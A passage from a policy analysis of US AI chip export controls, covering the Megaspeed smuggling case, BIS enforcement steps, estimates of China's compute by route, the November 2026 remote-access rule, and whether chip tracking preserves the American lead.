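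In his December testimony, Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He also said that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. This defense is narrow, because Nvidia was suspicious enough to block sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify on December 17, and senators could usefully ask him why the government didn't block sales itself.

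### From an alert to a penalty

When a chip stops responding or a count finds fewer chips than expected, the easiest response is to ask the operator. An honest operator can reconnect the chip, show a repair record or report that it has moved the server. If officials suspect a crime, they may prefer to start with the supplier's records, which they can examine without alerting the customer. In the Megaspeed case, Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records about a month before it sent agents to Megaspeed, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

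If the answers don't resolve the discrepancy, officials can inspect the site, but they need local cooperation because BIS agents have no general right to enter a building in Singapore or Malaysia. The June 2025 check at Megaspeed, for example, was voluntary. A refusal is informative, and BIS could respond by withholding approval for further chips.

The next step can be to stop sales, or this can happen earlier if another shipment is about to leave. A supplier can do this in a day, without a public notice or proof of a crime. The instruction to stop has to reach every distributor and server maker, and Nvidia's block appears to have failed because it didn't. Nvidia asked for and got BIS's permission to keep replacing Megaspeed's failed parts under warranty. Refusing to replace them would have made little difference, because at the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year mentioned earlier, 50,000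 chips would need only about 225 replacements a year.

The government can then put the company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Suppliers need a license to send a listed company any goods covered by US export rules, and BIS normally refuses. It granted only 16 new licenses involving listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Before it listed Megaspeed, Commerce hadn't added anyone since October 2025, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

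How well a listing works depends on its wording and on the government's ability to spot new front companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that Megaspeed's listing would hardly affect its chip purchases because the listing lacked a footnote extending the ban to goods made abroad. BIS disagreed, saying that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever they are made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely agrees with BIS, because a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips.

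Front companies are a more lasting problem. In 2024 BIS moved against several Pakistani firms that it said were buying for an organization on the list since 2014, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). A chip smuggler could likewise register a new company within weeks. Since November 2026, most companies without an American headquarters or parent have needed a license for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. This gives BIS another way to catch a new front company, because officials will at least see its name before the chips leave.

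Prosecution takes longest and requires the strongest evidence. By November 2026 the government had charged 17 defendants in six chip smuggling investigations. A conviction may deter others, but it's unlikely to bring the chips back from China, where vendors can sell them legally. David Peters, the head of export enforcement, has asked Congress to extend the time limit for bringing export cases from five years to ten, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. That would give prosecutors more time to pursue complicated smuggling networks, though most of the chips would be obsolete by the time of a trial.

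Criminal investigators sometimes have good reason to want other officials to hold back, since a public blacklisting can alert suspects, who may then destroy records. But Megaspeed could keep importing chips while the criminal case continued. A confidential order barring every supplier from selling to the company would protect the investigation better than an Entity List notice and still prevent further chips from leaving.

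### What BIS has to work with

BIS received $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027. Funding for enforcement would rise from $122 million to $301 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the request would pay for 290 new special agents, 57 analysts and the additional officers overseas. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle.

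BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, covering all kinds of exports. Only 54 of the checks took place before shipment. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 percent of them, or about 65 each if all 25 of the current overseas posts had been filled. The actual workload was probably heavier, since BIS had only 12 such officers in June 2025. An officer with more than one check a week, often in several countries, has little time to open boxes and test samples of chips.

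BIS also points to its penalties, which rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The increase is evidence of tougher enforcement in general but not of success against chip smuggling. One of the largest penalties, $95 million, was for exports by the chip design company Cadence, and a later $252 million settlement was over chipmaking equipment from Applied Materials.

Nvidia has much more money, but The Business Times reports that only about three dozen of its 42,000 employees work on trade compliance. Requiring Nvidia and its assembly partners to keep one reconciled list of customers and serial numbers could save BIS a lot of work, provided officials checked samples themselves.

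### The cost of false alarms

Suppose exporters have supplied 1,000 foreign data centers, 20 of which are diverting chips, and a location check flags 18 of those 20. It also flags 5 percent of the other 980, or 49 data centers. Only 18 of the 67 alerts, about 27 percent, are correct. If officials immediately cut off every data center that was flagged, most of those they cut off would not have diverted any chips.

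Asking questions first reduces the number of sites inspectors need to visit. If repair records and repeat checks clear 39 of the 49 honest sites, inspectors have 28 sites left to visit, including the 18 real cases. BIS could manage 28 visits, which is a good reason to count alerts by site instead of by chip.

A mistaken sales stop can be expensive. If BIS wrongly held up an order of 10,000 chips at $25,000 each, $250 million of equipment would arrive late. A customer borrowing at 8 percent would pay about $1.7 million in interest for each month of delay while its new data center earned nothing, and it might well try Huawei for its next order.

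A mistaken listing is hard to undo because the committee that runs the Entity List adds companies by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote (Federal Register, 2024). The November 2026 listing included Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Alibaba calls the listing erroneous and says Apex never diverted restricted chips. The Commerce Department may have evidence it hasn't published, but a lender can lend to a company without knowing where the company's servers are.

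Some false alarms begin with confusion about the rules, which BIS could reduce by answering questions. But *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. A data center manager who can't find out how to report moving a server from Johor to Penang may not report it, and an inspector may then look for the server in Johor and not find it.

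## Whether tracking keeps the United States ahead

Congress wants to track chips to stop smuggling to China and thereby keep American AI ahead. Tracking could stop the smuggling but do little to preserve that lead, because smuggling is only one of four ways Chinese developers get compute. They also buy American chips legally, rent them in other countries, and buy chips from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

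### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, tries to count every chip available to Chinese companies. Its total is about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. One H100 equivalent is the peak speed of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. A second ChinaTalk article with the same title starts from the compute that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrives at about 2.8 million. The two estimates were compared only after both were finished, so their agreement is somewhat reassuring. Even so, the first article claims confidence only that its total is right to within an order of magnitude.

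The table uses Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips instead of ChinaTalk's 452,000 because Epoch checked evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains against evidence of chips on sale in China.

| Route | H100 equivalents | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk |
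| Remote access to chips abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Remote access is the hardest to estimate. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

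These numbers are already out of date. According to Epoch AI, Huawei alone will add about 880,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, nearly as much as all the Chinese chipmakers in ChinaTalk's count had supplied before. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that in October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put China's total at 4.6 million and expected it to reach 8.8 million in 2027. IFP expected rented compute to make up 2.8 million of the 2027 total, up from 1 million, but it made the forecast before Washington restricted renting in November.

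### What would disappear if smuggling stopped

If location verification had worked perfectly from the start and no chip had ever reached China illegally, the other three routes in the table would still add up to 2.39 million H100 equivalents. The share of the total that would disappear depends on where the true figure falls in Epoch's range.

| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smuggled chips** | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
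| **Other three routes** | 2.39 million | 2.39 million | 2.39 million |
| **China's total** | 2.68 million | 3.05 million | 3.99 million |
| **Share that would disappear** | 11% | 22% | 40% |
| **Equivalent in algorithmic progress** | About 1 month | About 2.5 months | About 5 months |

The last row uses Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year. If the other routes were also at the far ends of their ranges, the share could be as low as 8 percent or as high as 51 percent.

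A real program would achieve less, because it can only reduce future smuggling. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in about 480,000 H100 equivalents in 2025, with a range of 189,000 to 1.29 million. If they would otherwise bring in the same amount in 2027, stopping all of it would remove 5 to 31 percent of the 4.2 million that IFP expects China to add. The real figure could be higher, because the same crate holds more compute with each new generation of chips.

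Smuggling matters more in an earlier IFP projection. Astral Codex Ten reports that, with no exports to China, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. The difference implies that smuggled chips would make up about two-thirds of the compute China added. IFP assumed that smugglers would take 4 percent of planned American output, or 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

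The projection also depends on how much Huawei makes. IFP expected Huawei to make the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, a range David Feith cites in a Hudson Institute paper. Epoch's later estimate of Huawei's output equals about 260,000 B300s by the performance measure in the export rules. Using Epoch's estimate, smuggled chips would be about half of what China added, and less than half after counting rented chips and those from other Chinese makers.

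Chinese companies can also switch between smuggling chips, buying them legally and renting them abroad. When Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, smuggling surged, and Epoch AI says that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the restriction ended in July. A Chinese company that lost its smuggler in 2025 could have rented the same chips in Malaysia, and the computing power available to China would hardly have changed. Tracking is therefore worth more if the other routes are closed too.

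### A chip in Malaysia with a user in China

Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites a 2025 Financial Times report that the two companies were training their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia. Non-Chinese companies owned the data centers and had bought the Nvidia chips legally.

The developer sends its code and training data over the internet, trains the model on the chips in Malaysia, and downloads the weights. It can then run the model in China on whatever chips it has. The chips in Malaysia would pass every location check and inspection throughout.

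Until November 2026, the legal position was unclear. A 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but didn't specify whether renting counted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

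In its April count, ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centers. The Financial Times report is good evidence against this. Delay matters most between chips that are training the same model, and those chips can all be in one building in Johor. The delay between that building and an engineer supervising the training from Hangzhou matters much less.

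In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Their share of this training compute is higher because they are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. The article also cites an analysis in which Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Those laboratories could only have rented the chips or bought them from smugglers.

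China's national total of chips can be misleading because cluster size also matters. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough compute in one place for at least one laboratory to keep up, even if the United States has more overall. It puts the leading American training runs at around 100,000 chips. One Chinese vendor of smuggled chips told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Some smuggling is far larger, as the Super Micro case suggests, but many smuggled chips are probably too scattered to train a frontier model together.

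### The November 2026 rule on renting

BIS issued its rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work. WilmerHale takes this unusual arrangement as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data center that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another restricted country. A chip's rating in these units is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 rates 15,832, so the limit equals about 758 H100s, or 223 of the newer B300s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

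The exporter must find out who the data center's customers are and who owns them. If the data center won't disclose this, BIS presumes the exporter knows about the forbidden use. This is a big change from the earlier "knowledge" standard. The rule also covers customers that train or provide models on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

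Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that they can apply for an exclusion if the chips run only a commercial recommender system, which is software that chooses the next video or product to show someone. This exclusion could be useful to ByteDance.

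Chinese developers could try to stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips from each of many operators. To replace 1.2 million H100s this way, they would need almost 1,600 unconnected data centers. They couldn't combine these data centers for a large training run, because the rule adds together sites that share work. This part of the rule looks well designed.

Other parts of the rule are weaker. It doesn't cover data centers in the United States, so a Chinese company could rent the same chips there, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. BIS will decide applications case by case and hasn't said which factors it will consider, so a permissive official could approve most of them. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule vigorously, since President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang a week after BIS issued it.

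BIS may also lack the authority to prohibit this kind of renting. It now claims that its 2023 rule prohibited it all along, which is hard to reconcile with its own earlier advice. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. If a court struck down the rule, Congress could still give BIS that authority.

Location verification can't show who is renting a chip. A registry could still help BIS decide whom to question, because a data center with 30,000 H100s could easily exceed the limit and one with 300 couldn't do so on its own.

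The first effects appeared within weeks. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and services in 2027 but was considering moving up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report cited in Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases and that data centers in the region have spare capacity.

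The spare capacity creates a new risk of smuggling, because operators with idle chips and loans to repay have more reason to sell to smugglers, and Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips have more reason to buy them. Location checks will probably be more useful after the November rule than before it.

### Chips that Washington agreed to sell

Tracking is irrelevant to chips that the government allows Nvidia to sell to China. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s there before April 2025, for almost $18 billion. They come to only about 220,000 H100 equivalents, but that understates their value because the H20, though slow at arithmetic, moves data in and out of memory very quickly. It is arguably better than an H100 for running finished models, according to ChinaTalk's April count.

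The administration then restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, relented in July, and announced in August that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). Beijing responded by restricting imports of the H20.

Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales could have changed China's total more than perfect tracking. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An H200 has the same performance rating as an H100, so the licenses covered at least that many H100 equivalents, more than Epoch's median estimate of everything smuggled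 through 2025. Delivering them all would have raised China's total by about 29 percent in the median case above, while perfect tracking would have reduced it by 22 percent.

None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped selling the H200 to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the December hearing that Nvidia had "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If she meant the H200 licenses, she was counting approvals as sales. Nvidia still sells some less advanced chips in the region, which brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October, according to Eastland.

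### What Congress has tried to restrict

Congress tried to limit these sales in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese ones could. The idea was that while chips are scarce, each one sold to China is one an American company can't use. Nvidia's lobbying, with White House support, kept the measure out of the 2025 defense bill. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million on the effort.

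The AI Overwatch Act is Banks's next attempt and, like the Chip Security Act, is part of the pending defense package. Eastland reports that it would block Blackwell-level chips from reaching China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. Both say it would also restrict remote access, which would give the November rule a firmer legal basis. According to Eastland, the act would leave H200 sales to the administration, so the largest legal route could reopen without a vote.

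A third measure in the package, the Match Act, deals with Chinese-made chips. It would limit the chipmaking tools that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML can sell to China and require them to get American permission to service restricted machines already there. If it works, it could well do more than tracking to preserve the American lead after 2028, because tracking has no effect on chips that China makes.

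### The lead in compute

ChinaTalk's April figure for China is 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including compute that China rents, or about 14 percent of a world total of 20 million. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China for training AI. The two figures are compatible because IFP's covers only training, and companies use much of their compute to run models.

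The gap in production is larger. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output comes to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's when measured in H100 equivalents. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gave a similar figure, 4 percent, assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips, and projected that the share would fall to 2 percent in 2027 even if Huawei doubled its production.

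Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Its memory speed is more competitive for the price. The 950DT version moves 4 terabytes a second and will probably cost around $20,000, while Nvidia's B300 moves 8 terabytes a second and costs roughly $40,000. A Chinese company would get about the same performance per dollar from either chip on work that depends mainly on memory speed, which includes much of running a chatbot. Nvidia's better software would still give its chips an advantage in practice.

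Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI chip's processor. Epoch estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use stockpiled foreign memory or smuggled memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Customs officers might slow Huawei more by catching memory shipments than by catching finished chips. Location verification for AI chips won't help them find the memory, because memory components can't sign the challenges that landmark servers send to check a chip's location.

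### The lead in capability

The American lead looks much smaller when measured by what the models can do. In August, the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT (2026), reported Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models were about seven months behind the leading American ones. In November, Tom's Hardware cited an Epoch comparison of just two models, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, that put the gap at six to seven months. IFP's October figure was 6.5 months.

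Open-weight models are a different group from Chinese models, since some Chinese models are closed and some open ones are American. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware suggests the Chinese lag could now grow to nine months. All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so they miss any that laboratories have kept internal.

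IFP's two figures are hard to reconcile if compute decides the race. At Aschenbrenner's rate of algorithmic progress, 16 times as much training compute is equivalent to about 29 months of such progress, but the measured lag is only 6.5 months. Chinese laboratories are getting much closer to the frontier than would be expected from their chips alone.

IFP gives much of the credit to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Beijing rejects American accusations that Chinese developers do this aggressively and maliciously. Published research also helps, and theft might. Chip tracking doesn't affect any of these. If compute kept translating into capability at the same low rate, even the high estimate of five months from stopping smuggling would amount to little more than one month of actual lead. This calculation is crude, and compute may matter more as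 American companies get better at preventing distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defenses in October.

### Are the controls slowing China?

There is good evidence that the controls have made work harder for Chinese developers. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that limited compute forced them to choose between improving their models now and preparing for further sanctions. According to Expansión, only two of the 22 notable models that Chinese companies had developed by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, so losing access to American ones must hurt. After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said, "It sets everyone back in China."

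The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* reports Jensen Huang's argument that restrictions haven't slowed China's progress. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but China lags by only about seven months after four years of controls, which supports his argument more than his critics usually admit. They can reply that the controls leaked badly and that the lag would have been shorter without them.

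The November rule is a fairly good test of the claim that compute controls slow China. If BIS enforces the rule and Chinese models are still about seven months behind at the end of 2027, the claim would look weak. A wider gap would support the claim, but less clearly, because Chinese laboratories are also losing access to distillation, which could widen the gap too.

### Are they helping Huawei?

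Nvidia and AMD say that tighter controls will push China to build a complete chip industry of its own. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). DeepSeek designed its V4 model to run well on Huawei's chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to optimize for it. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) finds that American controls have coincided with faster Chinese chip production, though the increase could have other causes.

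Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from 66 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2025, and Bernstein expected it to fall to 8 percent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). Bernstein would have expected 30 to 35 percent if Nvidia were selling the H200 in China, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. Bernstein also expects the market to reach $88 billion in 2028. If the same gap of 22 to 27 percentage points persisted until then, Nvidia would lose roughly $19 billion to $24 billion in sales that year.

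Washington and Beijing are both keeping Nvidia from winning back customers in China. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese chips to take nearly 90 percent of China's market in 2026, up from the 50 percent it forecast in December 2025, and it stresses Beijing's encouragement to buy Chinese.

The claim about helping Huawei depends on whether Huawei lacks customers or lacks the means to make more chips. The Institute for Progress paper *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that it lacks the means. In that case, American sales would add to China's compute without replacing any Huawei chips. The evidence from 2026 favors this view. Huawei's 950PR has risen about 20 percent in price as demand has exceeded supply, and Reuters reports that Chinese chipmakers can't make enough chips to replace what Tencent and the others would have bought from Nvidia.

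Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period. Higher prices give Huawei more money for research, and companies that rewrite their software for Huawei's chips have less reason to return to Nvidia's. But Huawei's market share caught up with Nvidia's in 2025 even though Nvidia was still selling in China for part of that year, so allowing sales doesn't seem to stop Huawei's growth. If unsold Ascend chips piled up whenever Nvidia could sell freely, IFP would be wrong about the near term. If Chinese memory production grew much faster than Epoch expects, the controls might have backfired in the way Nvidia warns.

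Chip tracking has only a small part in this dispute, because export controls cut companies in China off from Nvidia's chips whether or not anyone tracks chips sold elsewhere. But tracking makes the controls harder to evade, so anyone who thinks the controls are a mistake has reason to think better tracking makes the mistake worse.

### Does tracking allow more exports elsewhere?

The sponsors of the Chip Security Act expect better tracking to let Washington approve more sales to third countries. So far there is little sign of this. The administration approved the large Gulf sales in November 2025 without a tracking law. A year later, as Nvidia began to require tracking in Southeast Asia, BIS added its license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries.

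One part of the November rule does trade information for access. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent don't need the new license if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report giving the product, quantity, destination and companies involved. BIS could offer the same terms to a Malaysian cloud company that kept its chips under Nvidia's tracking system, but it would also have to require the company to disclose its large customers.

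Licensing records for 2027 should show whether the sponsors are right. If BIS approves applications from tracked data centers faster, or for larger amounts, tracking will have helped American companies sell abroad. If tracked and untracked data centers wait equally long, foreign buyers will have accepted monitoring for nothing, and Huawei's salespeople will be able to point that out.

Nvidia now accepts that Congress and the administration should decide which chips, and how many, can go to countries of concern, according to the news agency IANS. A limit on quantity would make tracking more important, because Chinese buyers who reached the limit would have a new reason to look for chips in Malaysia.
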